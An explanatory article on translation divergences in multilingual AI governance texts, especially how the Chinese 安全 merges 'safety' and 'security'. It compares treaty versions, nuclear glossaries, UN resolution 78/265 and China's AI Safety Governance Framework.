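# Safety versus security and other translation divergences in multilingual AI governance texts

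## How an international text comes to exist in several languages

International agreements and declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) usually exist in more than one language. Most provisions match well enough across versions, but sometimes a word in one version has a broader meaning than its counterpart in another. Two governments that accepted the same provision may then understand it differently. Such a difference in meaning is called a divergence.

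Suppose a future treaty obliges its parties to report "AI safety incidents" to one another, and the Chinese version uses 安全 (anquan), which means both "safety" and "security". A medical chatbot that recommends a lethal dose because of a design fault has caused a safety incident on any reading. A hacker who steals an unreleased model from a laboratory has caused what an English-speaking engineer would normally call a security incident, since "security" concerns deliberate threats. Officials working from the Chinese text could conclude that they must report the theft, while those working from the English could conclude that they need not. Settling what the parties must report first requires knowing the legal standing of each version.

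### The standing of a language version

An authentic text is a language version that the parties have adopted as the treaty itself. Many treaties have several, and these are ordinarily equally authentic, meaning that they have the same legal authority unless the treaty provides that one prevails. IPPT's *Article 18*, a treaty clause from an online collection of intellectual property law, uses the usual formula. The treaty has a "single original" in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, "all texts being equally authentic".

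The second paragraph of that clause provides for "official texts" in additional languages, which the organisation's director general establishes after consulting the interested governments. These are official translations, which a government or an organisation issues and endorses but which lack the authority of an authentic text. The terms are confusing because "official" sounds at least as strong as "authentic" but is weaker in treaty law.

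Relying on the wrong language version of a law can be expensive. The lawyers Love and Gupta describe a claim that Bedri Selmani, a Croatian investor, brought against Kosovo under its 2014 foreign investment law. The English version guaranteed equitable treatment, but the Albanian and Serbian versions did not. In August 2022 an arbitration tribunal held that the law contained no such guarantee and denied the claim. This was a national law, not a treaty, but a foreign reader of any translated AI rule runs the same kind of risk.

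Parties can also agree in advance that the version in one language, called the prevailing text, will apply if the versions diverge. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, makes authentic texts equally authoritative by default but allows this exception. Two states with no common language often choose English for the prevailing text. The arrangement has a political drawback, since at least one state must accept that the version its own legislators read will be overridden if it conflicts with the prevailing text.

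Resolutions and declarations may be published in as many languages as a treaty, but they create no treaty obligations, so a court will rarely have to choose between the versions. A divergence can still matter politically, because each government can quote the version that suits it, and negotiators who later draft a binding text tend to borrow wording that states have already accepted.

Sometimes there is no common text, and each government issues its own account of a meeting in its own words. A reader can compare these parallel statements, but no rule ranks one above the other. A difference between them may reflect a translator's choice, a deliberate omission or a disagreement about what the two sides agreed. Much of the official record of AI talks between the United States and China takes this form.

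### From the negotiating room to the adopted text

Negotiators usually work in one language, most often English, even when the finished treaty will have several authentic texts. They bargain over particular words and put square brackets around those still in dispute. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) reproduces such a draft from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). Delegates had three options for one paragraph of the preamble. One listed "safe" among the qualities that AI design should have, another referred to "technical robustness and safety", and the third used neither "safe" nor "safety".

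Council of Europe (2024) published the final text in English and French side by side. In the English version, the parties affirm their commitment to "fostering trustworthiness" of AI systems. The French version uses *fiabilité*, which is closer to "reliability". The difference is small and may never matter, but differences like it arise when negotiators agree on an abstract English term and someone else has to find an equivalent in another language.

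Translators have to find the matching term, often quickly. For example, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly's draft resolution *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024) is the Chinese version of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, and is marked "Original: English". The draft is dated 11 March 2024, and a production code at the foot of the first page includes the dates 15 and 18 March, which are probably when staff worked on the Chinese. Translators thus seem to have produced the Chinese wording in about a week. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March. The draft lists more than fifty states as sponsors, including the United States but not China.

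Legal and language staff then compare the versions. The EU employs lawyer-linguists to check that each version creates the same rights and duties. In a bilateral negotiation, a few officials in each foreign ministry may do this work. These reviewers are good at catching a wrong number, a missing sub-clause or a term that changes halfway through. Problems with a word like 安全 are harder for them to spot, because it correctly translates both "safety" and "security".

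Errors can also remain after the review. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but its Committee of Ministers did not approve corrections to the French text until 30 April 2025. Several parties had signed by then. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists a February 2025 signature by Canada, where French is one of two official languages.

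Once the parties adopt a translation as authentic, the translator's wording has the same authority as the wording the negotiators argued over.

Crevon and Legum (2022), two arbitration lawyers, use the 2007 investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia to show how odd this can be. Nobody on either delegation spoke the other side's language, so they negotiated in English. Yet the treaty has authentic versions in Slovak and Spanish. Crevon and Legum ask why these versions should carry any weight, given that their nuances come from translators who were not in the room and could not know what the negotiators had said.

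One argument for giving a treaty's language versions equal weight is that states conclude treaties, and negotiators are only their agents. When a treaty goes to a national legislature for approval, legislators overwhelmingly read it in their own language. The Mexican Senate considered the Spanish text, and there is no reason to think that Slovak legislators read anything but the Slovak. On this view, the Spanish and Slovak translations are better evidence of what each country accepted than the English original.

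This argument is persuasive about authority but less reassuring about accuracy. Crevon and Legum overstate a little when they write that no member of either delegation could have reviewed the Slovak and Spanish versions, since a Slovak negotiator who had worked in English could presumably check the Slovak against the English. But neither team could check the other side's version or compare the Slovak directly with the Spanish. If each legislature then approves the version in front of it, a divergence can go unnoticed at every stage until a dispute depends on the meaning of the word.

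Even the clause that lists a text's authentic languages can differ between versions. Turkey and Turkmenistan negotiated their 1992 investment treaty in English. According to Love and Gupta, the English version lists English and Russian as the authentic languages, while the Russian version lists Turkish, Turkmen, Russian and English. Turkmenistan later tried to rely on a Turkish text, but three separate tribunals held that only the English and Russian versions were authentic.

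### The main AI texts by status and language

| Text | Legal status | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Treaty; binds the parties that ratify it once it is in force | English and French, equally authentic |
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU regulation; binding law in the member states | The EU's 24 official languages, equally authentic |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Non-binding | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish |
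| Declarations of the AI summits (from 2023) | Non-binding | Usually English, sometimes with the host's language |
| Chinese policy documents on AI | National policy | Chinese, often with an official English translation |
| Accounts of US–China meetings | Usually parallel statements | English from Washington; Chinese, often with an English translation, from Beijing |

The binding texts in the table have no authentic Chinese version. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) lists the negotiators of the Council of Europe convention as the 46 member states, the EU and 11 others, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, to enter into force, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Japan has signed, but its legislators will read a Japanese translation,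 and any Chinese text would also be a translation. The EU AI Act is the law of a single bloc, and a company in Shenzhen that reads it in Chinese is also reading a translation.

Chinese has a stronger official status in the non-binding texts. It is one of the six official languages of the UN, so the UN itself issues a Chinese version of every General Assembly resolution on AI. Summit declarations are less consistent in the languages they are issued in. China joined the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the British government published it in English.

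Chinese policy documents are translated in the other direction, so English readers depend on the translator's choice of words. The best-known is the 全球人工智能治理倡议 (quanqiu rengong zhineng zhili changyi, "Global AI Governance Initiative"), which Beijing launched in 2023. China submitted the Chinese text to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva (China, 2025). The cover page has a disclaimer that the views are those of the contributors and not necessarily the UN's, so the initiative's presence on a UN website does not make it a UN document.

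The official languages of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, are Russian and Chinese. An English version of its leaders' statement on AI, in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, contains both "safe and responsible AI" and "a balance between development and security". A reader cannot tell from the English alone whether the Chinese uses different words for "safe" and "security" or the same word for both.

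No global AI treaty with an authentic Chinese text has yet been confirmed. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) noted in August 2026 that there was no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. The nearest candidate is an agreement made outside the UN to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more states signed later, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and Fudan University (2026) reported seven signatures on 31 July alone. Membership is open to every state, and the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications.

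The WAICO agreement is a mostly institutional treaty about AI. It creates a council and a secretariat, settles how they vote and who pays, and gives them the task of aligning national AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Neither Magliveras nor the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement names its authentic languages. Since China proposed the organisation and hosts it, an authentic Chinese text is likely.

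China's English accounts of the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization differ slightly. Xinhua's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026), the state news agency's Chinese report of the signing ceremony, describes the aim as developing AI in a direction that is 有益、安全、公平 (youyi, anquan, gongping). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) follows the Chinese structure, with development "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's English report, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), has "ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair". This is a more demanding aim, because AI can develop in a safe direction for a long time without being safe.

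Both English accounts use "safe" for 安全, and neither uses "secure". Yet Article 2 of the agreement, as Magliveras reports it in English, includes promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. If Chinese turns out to be an authentic language of the agreement, the Chinese wording corresponding to "safe, secure" will have the same legal force as the English, unless the parties have agreed that another text prevails.

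## What the Chinese word 安全 covers

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety" and "security". A seat belt is a 安全带 (anquandai), and the UN Security Council is the 安全理事会 (anquan lishihui). In both names, 安全 means that someone is out of danger, whatever the source. English uses "safety" for the belt and "security" for the council, and swapping them would sound wrong, though few English speakers could state the rule. Engineers do have a rule for distinguishing the two words, and a phrase such as "safe, secure" AI relies on it.

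### Safety and security in engineering

In engineering English, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Security means protecting a system or asset against deliberate threats.

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines the discipline as "the management of hazards" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, often arising from the way parts work together. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, never of a single component. Good brakes do not make a car safe if its software applies them on a motorway for no reason. Security engineers more often start with something an owner wants to protect and draw a boundary around it.

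The two disciplines have separate standards. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, compares them in *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article published in Chinese and English. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as keeping information confidential, intact and available. The table summarizes Zhao's comparison.

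| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How does the system avoid causing intolerable harm? | How do its owners protect assets against threats, misuse and unauthorised acts? |
| Sources of harm | Faults, limits of performance, disturbances in the surroundings, foreseeable misuse, failures of organisation | Attackers, insiders, malware, compromised suppliers, inputs crafted to fool a model |
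| Methods | Hazard analysis, tracing possible accidents back to combinations of faults, testing | Threat modelling, authorised break-in attempts, access control, encryption |
| Evidence | Hazards covered, failure rates, share of faults that self-checks detect | Threats covered, attack routes blocked, vulnerabilities dealt with |

A low rate of accidental failure can be good evidence of safety but nearly worthless as evidence of security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of a fault that users trigger by accident one time in a million. A safety engineer might accept that rate, but an attacker who learns how to trigger the fault can do it every time. In machine learning, safety work therefore tends to reduce the average loss in the situations a model is likely to meet, while security work tries to limit the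 largest loss an adversary can cause.

Zhao borrows a quicker test from Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper by two specialists in critical systems such as flight controls. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao adds that this is not a complete definition, but it sorts many AI cases well:

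- A self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light and hits her. No part has broken and nobody has attacked the car. This is a safety failure.
- An attacker questions a chatbot until it reproduces confidential records from its training data. The chatbot goes on working normally, but its owner has lost control of an asset. This is a security failure.
- An attacker gets past the check on a car's software updates and installs a version that alters how readily the car detects obstacles. The car then hits someone. The environment has harmed the system, and the system has harmed the environment.

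Zhao uses the tampered update to show how a security problem can defeat a safety claim, such as a manufacturer's claim that its car has a safeguard for every hazardous scenario its engineers identified. A safety feature can also create a security problem. An emergency maintenance password, for example, gives attackers a new target.

The test depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Bloomfield and Rushby think that people who assess AI often draw it too narrowly, around the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. An employee who leaks a model is part of the environment if the system is just the software, but part of the system if it is the whole laboratory.

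Misuse is even harder to classify. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb has hostile intentions, which suggests security, but the harm comes from the system, which suggests safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), which distinguishes the two by intent, acknowledges this difficulty. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Critics say that the bomb instructions are too naive to endanger anyone. A security researcher can reply that the restriction still failed, however poor the instructions are. Both can be right, because the critics are assessing how dangerous the output is and the researcher is assessing whether the restriction held.

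### How compounds separate the meanings, and where they fail

Chinese usually distinguishes safety from security by putting another word in front of 安全, and Chinese readers understand the resulting terms without trouble. 功能安全 (gongneng anquan, "functional safety") concerns whether electronic controls protect as intended. 网络安全 (wangluo anquan, literally "network 安全") is cybersecurity, and 国家安全 (guojia anquan) is national security. The distinction is clearest with food, where 食品安全 (shipin anquan) is food safety, meaning that what people eat will not poison them. Food security, meaning that the country has enough to eat, is 粮食安全 (liangshi anquan), which uses a word for grain.

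The method works when the first word suggests a familiar kind of danger or belongs to a fixed expression, but not when it only names the thing in question. For example, 系统安全 (xitong anquan, "system 安全") could mean system safety or system security. Even fixed expressions are not always translated literally. Zhao lists three Chinese vehicle standards with 信息安全 (xinxi anquan, "information security") in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

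The compounds also don't give Chinese a general term for safety alone or security alone, so a writer who means the whole of either has to use plain 安全. Functional safety is only one branch of safety. A car whose sensors work as designed but cannot cope with fog falls under a different standard, which has its own compound, 预期功能安全 (yuqi gongneng anquan, "safety of the intended functionality"). Similarly, information security and cybersecurity together leave out physical guards and the vetting of suppliers.

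人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan, "AI 安全") is ambiguous in the same way as 系统安全, because "AI" names a technology without indicating whether the system causes the harm or suffers it. A conference on 人工智能安全 could cover biased medical advice or stolen models, and probably covers both. Context makes the meaning clear when an article deals with only one of them, but it helps less when a single phrase needs both meanings. Engineers use the term "safety-security co-assurance" for coordinated work by safety and security teams. Zhao finds that in Chinese this becomes 安全-安全协同保证, roughly "joint assurance of 安全 and 安全". "Security-informed safety" becomes 安全知悉的安全, "安全 that is informed about 安全".

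Zhao complains that Chinese researchers have no easy, permanent way to record the difference between safety and security in a title, a database field or a checklist, so they have to explain it each time. He does not suggest that they fail to understand it. In the case of the tampered update, reviewers whose papers mention only 安全问题 (anquan wenti, "安全 problems") might ask whether the engineers had listed enough hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

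That story is plausible but invented. Zhao gives no count of failed reviews or resulting accidents, so it is hard to know how much harm the ambiguity does in practice. The awkward phrases are better evidence, because they show that compounds fail to resolve the ambiguity in the work where safety and security engineers most need to talk to each other.

### The political meaning

安全 also has a political meaning that neither engineering definition covers. In April 2014 China's leader, Xi Jinping, set out the 总体国家安全观 (zongti guojia anquan guan), usually translated as the "holistic view of national security". He named eleven fields, including political, military, economic, cultural, ecological and nuclear security, and treated them as parts of one whole, with political security as the foundation. Political security includes, above all, the Communist Party's hold on power.

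China's National Security Law of 2015 is similarly broad. It defines national security as a condition in which the state's political power, sovereignty, territory, people's welfare, economic development and other major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal or external threats. The list of national security fields has grown since 2014. The versions state media publish each April for National Security Education Day now include about twenty fields, including 人工智能安全.

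If a chatbot gives a Chinese user an account of a historical event that contradicts the official one, an engineer would probably see neither a safety failure nor a security failure, because nobody is hurt and nobody has broken into anything. A Chinese official could call it an 安全 problem, using the word within its usual meaning. A translator then has no good English word for it, because "safety" hides the political concern and "security" may make the reader think of hackers or armies.

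The political meaning of 安全 also appears in compounds that look technical. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires those who protect data to follow the holistic view of national security. Not every use of 安全 is political, and an engineer may use it to mean only that a car's brakes are safe. "National security" is an elastic phrase in English too, but English speakers can discuss "AI safety" without using a word from that phrase, while Chinese speakers have to use 安全 for both.

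### Zhao's proposal for 安保

Zhao wants to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (anbao) for security, or 安保性 (anbaoxing) for security as a property. AI safety would remain 人工智能安全, and AI security would become 人工智能安保. "Security-informed safety" could then be 安保知情安全, which uses different words for security and safety.

安保 is an ordinary word associated with 安全保卫 (anquan baowei, "protection and guarding"). Zhao illustrates its current use with a liaison arrangement that the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies set up in 2022 to protect staff and projects. Zhao also considers 安防 (anfang), but Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Another candidate, 保密性 (baomixing), means only confidentiality.

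Zhao would keep existing official names. An author who cites the 网络安全法 (wangluo anquan fa, "Cybersecurity Law") would use that title, then explain that the article calls the field itself 网络安保. Authors would also give the English word in brackets when they first use either Chinese term. He hopes to start with new papers, textbooks, glossaries and project documents, and to let the usage spread if people find it helpful.

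Zhao answers three objections. He thinks the strongest is that the existing usage is too settled to change, since 安全 is in laws, standards, university subjects and professional qualifications. He replies that he is not asking anyone to replace those names, and that the settled usage makes change more urgent because the ambiguity passes into forms and databases, where no surrounding conversation can clear it up. This is a good argument that the ambiguity does damage, but it does not show that a new term can displace an old one. The two-track scheme also leaves the old word in legislation, where a government lawyer would most want a clear distinction.

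Some object that 安保 does not sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't at first either. He also likes the term's association with public order, because attacks on AI systems and connected cars no longer concern only IT departments. The remaining objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao replies that doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments even though these are closely connected.

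Zhao accepts that 安保性 will die out if it does not make communication easier. Even if the term caught on, 安全 would keep its political meaning, because 国家安全 is fixed in law and doctrine and nobody is proposing to replace it with 国家安保. 人工智能安全 would no longer mean protection from attackers, but it would still mean both freedom from accidental harm and a field of national security.

### One word in other languages, two in French

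Like Chinese, several other languages have one word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues point out that Russian does. The Russian word, безопасность (bezopasnost), literally means "absence of danger". Spanish *seguridad* and German *Sicherheit* also cover both meanings.

Specialists writing in these languages add qualifiers, as Chinese specialists do. In Spanish, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls safety *seguridad tecnológica* ("technological") and security *seguridad física* ("physical"). German nuclear regulators use a related noun, *Sicherung*, for protection against sabotage and theft, and many German engineers use the English words "Safety" and "Security".

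Japanese writes "safety" with the same two characters as Chinese, 安全 (anzen), but has borrowed セキュリティ (sekyuriti) from English for "security". A list of nuclear abbreviations from Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, uses both words to translate "Nuclear Safety and Security Group". It translates "security" in the name of the US National Nuclear Security Administration as 安全保障 (anzen hosho), the term for the security of a state. Japanese has three expressions for meanings that Chinese can express with 安全 alone.

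French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but their meanings swap between industries. In nuclear energy, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security. In aviation, *sécurité* means safety, and *sûreté* means protection against hijackers and saboteurs. AI belongs to neither industry, so a French translator working on a text about it has to choose which convention to follow. A reader used to the other convention could mistake safety for security and vice versa.

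English speakers are not always consistent either. The entry for *nuclear security* (2021) in the Digital Europa Thesaurus, an EU vocabulary, opens with a warning not to confuse the term with nuclear safety. Clements and StJohn-Green say in their 2023 conference paper, *Safety Versus Security*, that the nuclear industry's "Safety-First" culture can obscure the difference.

### How the nuclear field divided the word

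Nuclear officials had a practical reason to treat safety and security separately. According to Qi and colleagues, when the United States considered sharing its techniques with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to share. Explaining how to prevent a reactor accident reveals little sensitive information, but explaining how nuclear material is guarded may reveal how to steal it.

Chinese specialists now say 核安全 (he anquan) for nuclear safety and 核安保 (he anbao) for nuclear security. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) uses the same terms. It is the work of experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. They began work in 2011, and China coordinated the first edition, published in 2015. The glossary has no legal status, but it shows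 that the Chinese government can accept 安保 as a technical term in an international text.

| English | Chinese | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuclear safety | 核安全 | *sûreté nucléaire* | ядерная безопасность (yadernaya bezopasnost) |
| nuclear security | 核安保 | *sécurité nucléaire* | физическая ядерная безопасность (fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost, "physical" nuclear security) |

The glossary's entries on nuclear safety include accidents, safety limits and the protection of workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Its entries on nuclear security include a device built to expose people to radiation.

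Elsewhere in the glossary the division is less tidy. "Positive security assurances" are promises by nuclear-weapon states to help a country that faces nuclear attack, and the Chinese term, 积极安全保证 (jiji anquan baozheng), uses 安全. This is reasonable because the promise concerns the security of a state, while 安保 refers to guarding things and people. But a reader cannot assume that every "security" in English will be 安保 in Chinese. In what looks like a plain mistake, the French version of an entry on spent fuel attributes a quotation from an IAEA *safety* guide to the *Sécurité nucléaire* series, which is the agency's series on security.

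Outside specialist texts, Chinese writers have often kept the broad word. The Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, where Xi spoke in March 2014, was called 核安全峰会 (he anquan fenghui) in Chinese. *"核安全"英语怎么说?*, a Chinese web page for learners of English, prints part of his speech with a translation. Within a few lines, 安全 or a phrase containing it is translated as "safety", "security" and "safeguards". The same page gives the English title of a 2019 government white paper, 《中国的核安全》 (Zhongguo de he anquan), as "Nuclear Safety in China". These are only two examples, and both are older than the 2022 glossary, but they suggest that specialists adopted 核安保 while other writers continued to use 核安全 in its broader sense.

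Similar confusion arises between Russian and English. One entry in Multitran, a user-edited dictionary, translates "nuclear safety and security" with the single phrase ядерная безопасность. A 2016 English-language article by Surchina, a Russian diplomat, uses "nuclear safety" for protecting nuclear materials and "nuclear security" for protecting power plants, which is nearly the reverse of the IAEA's usage.

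Some concepts involve both safety and security. *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of "Nuclear Failsafe"* (Zhu, 2025) examines one of them. "Nuclear fail-safe" refers to measures that reduce the risk that someone will use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authority. Mistaken use is a safety problem and unauthorized use is a security problem, so a translator who had to choose between 安全 and 安保 would lose half of the idea.

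The nuclear case gives Zhao some support, since 安保 evidently does not sound too strange for technical use and five governments could agree on it. But the nuclear specialists had an international agency, decades of separate rules and a strong reason to care, and AI researchers have less of all three.

### Whether one word suits AI

The division between safety and security may be unnecessary in AI. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many English-speaking AI researchers already use "safety" for nearly everything. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for governments, counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which covers AI systems that act for their users, treats safety as an umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial".

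If that is what "AI safety" means, 人工智能安全 translates it well. A narrower Chinese term would be wrong because it would be more precise than the English. *The Conscience Fallacy* goes further and argues that the "safety" frameworks of the leading AI developers are closer to security, because they enforce boundaries their developers chose and do not show that the risk from the whole deployed system is acceptable. If so, a translator who chose the engineering word for "safety" would mislead readers about what these frameworks do.

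There is also a methodological case for using one word for both safety and security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat, such as an attacker, as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often cover threats too.

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI risk management must cover safety and security together. They want people to name both objectives, which a single word like 安全 does not do, because otherwise one tends to be overlooked. They searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, and the report is now old. Their example from medicine is stronger. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk management rules for the safety of medical devices, but these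 general rules were not enough to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. The agency had to issue guidance on it in 2014, and Congress legislated on the same point in 2022.

Zhao makes the same point about language. He cites a framework by the engineers Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly in which safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange information at agreed points. This requires each team to know which problems belong to it. Engineers who study the connection between safety and security have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe", meaning that an attack can undo the grounds for calling a system safe. With 安全 in both places, the slogan becomes "if it is not 安全, it is not 安全", a tautology of no use to an engineer. The framework for agentic systems also defines security separately under its umbrella, to trace how an attack leads to an unsafe action.

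This reply is convincing about analysis but less so about naming. One broad word can work well for a research field or a summit, particularly if the organisers want to discuss accidents and attacks together. But people who have to act on the word need to know what it covers. Qi and colleagues imagine the United States proposing an international agreement on "AI safety" that is meant to cover attacks as well as accidents. Other governments, used to separate nuclear talks on safety and security, might be surprised to find security included. Officials who read 安全 in a Chinese draft would probably have assumed that it was, and some might have assumed that political security was too.

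## How AI documents render safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", so anyone translating a Chinese AI document into English has to choose one or use both. Translating "safe and secure" into Chinese requires finding a second word or leaving something out. Governments, standards committees and newspapers have made different choices, and some have switched from one paragraph to the next.

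### The UN resolution in six languages

The United States led the effort on resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). The resolution uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout, and the same three adjectives are in the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

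The table shows how these terms were translated into the other official languages. The English and French wordings are from the draft that went to the Assembly, and the rest are from the final text.

| Language | Adjectives in the title | Literal back-translation | "Reliable" in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy | – | reliable |
| Chinese | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai) | safe/secure, reliable and worthy of trust | 可靠 (kekao) |
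| French | *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* | safe, secured and worthy of trust | *fiables* |
| Spanish | *seguros y fiables* | safe/secure and reliable | *fiables* |
| Russian | безопасных, защищенных и надежных (bezopasnykh, zashchishchennykh i nadezhnykh) | safe, protected and reliable | надежными (nadezhnymi) |
| Arabic | المأمونة والمؤمَّنة والموثوقة (al-ma'muna wal-mu'ammana wal-mawthuqa) | safe, secured and trusted | موثوقة (mawthuqa) |

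Because 安全 means both "safe" and "secure", the Chinese translators avoided repeating it by translating "secure" as 可靠, which means "reliable". 安全 and 可靠 are a familiar pair in Chinese, and the title reads naturally. But a reliable system is not necessarily secure, since it can perform its task consistently for years and still be easy to break into.

The Chinese phrase loses less than the back-translation suggests, because its first adjective conveys both safety and security, and the phrase adds reliability. The Spanish translators also used one word for both meanings but added nothing, so *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024) has two adjectives where the English has three.

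The Chinese translation causes a further problem in the definition. The English text describes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems with a list of qualities that includes "reliable". The UN General Assembly's Chinese text uses 可靠 for both "secure" and "reliable", which makes the definition partly circular. The Spanish, Russian and Arabic versions instead use the same word for "trustworthy" and "reliable". Only the French version, *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (2024), has separate words for "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "reliable".

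The English definition lists qualities such as being human-centric, explainable, ethical, inclusive and privacy preserving. It does not mention accidents or attackers, so neither translators nor English readers can learn from it how a safe system differs from a secure one.

The English and Chinese versions of the same sentence also differ in a way unrelated to 安全. The English includes the qualities in the definition of the phrase, while the Chinese ends the definition after the stages of a system's life cycle and then lists the qualities as things the systems 必须 (bixu, "must") have. In a treaty, this difference could turn a description into an obligation, but the resolution is not binding, so it probably doesn't matter here.

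Later paragraphs use nouns, and the Chinese translators return to 安全 for "security". Paragraph 6(f) encourages investment in physical security and the security of AI systems, translated as 实体安全 (shiti anquan) and 人工智能系统安全 (rengong zhineng xitong anquan). The same word translates "safety" in paragraph 6(p), where "online safety" is 在线安全 (zaixian anquan). A lawyer tracing "security" through the Chinese text would therefore have to follow two words, each of which also translates something else. The Arabic version uses different nouns, *amn* for security in paragraph 6(f) and *salama* for online safety.

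The Russian version gives "secure" a distinct adjective in the title but uses безопасность for "security" in paragraph 6(f). It also translates "safeguards" as меры безопасности (mery bezopasnosti, "measures of safety/security"). Paragraph 6(i) of the English text encourages safeguards for intellectual property, so a literal translation of the Russian would encourage states to protect copyright with "safety measures".

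Later drafters may well copy these choices. Anyone preparing a Chinese text of the WAICO agreement, which refers to "safe, secure" AI, had the UN's 安全、可靠 as a precedent. *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) is another precedent. It is the Chinese version of "Guidelines for secure AI system development", which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies from 17 other countries. Its title uses 安全 for "secure". No second Chinese word was needed because the English title has only one of the two adjectives, but a reader could easily translate the Chinese title back into English as guidelines for developing *safe* AI systems.

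### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In the resolution, two English words correspond to one Chinese word. China's 人工智能安全治理框架 (rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia, "AI 安全 governance framework") presents the opposite problem, since one Chinese word has two possible English translations. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the framework in September 2024 with an English version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Because the committee chose the English words itself, they are better evidence than a foreign translation.

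All the Chinese phrases in the next table contain 安全.

| Chinese | TC260's English | Literal back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| 发展和安全并重 (fazhan he anquan bingzhong) | "equal emphasis on development and security" | development and 安全 given equal weight |
| 人工智能安全风险 (rengong zhineng anquan fengxian) | "AI safety risks" | AI 安全 risks |
| 安全风险 (anquan fengxian), in the heading of section 2.1 | "Safety and security risks" | 安全 risks |
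| 信息内容安全 (xinxi neirong anquan) | "information and content safety" | 安全 of information content |
| 意识形态安全 (yishi xingtai anquan) | "ideological security" | 安全 of ideology |
| 供应链安全 (gongyinglian anquan) | "supply chain security" | 安全 of the supply chain |
| 安全防护 (anquan fanghu) | "security protection" in section 4.2.1, "safety protection" in section 5.1 | 安全 protection |

The first two phrases are two items apart in the opening list of principles. A few lines later, the committee wants AI to be "safe" and wants to protect national "security". In Section 3.2.1, the committee uses both English words in one sentence, warning that AI-generated content can threaten the "safety" of citizens' lives and property, national "security" and ideological "security".

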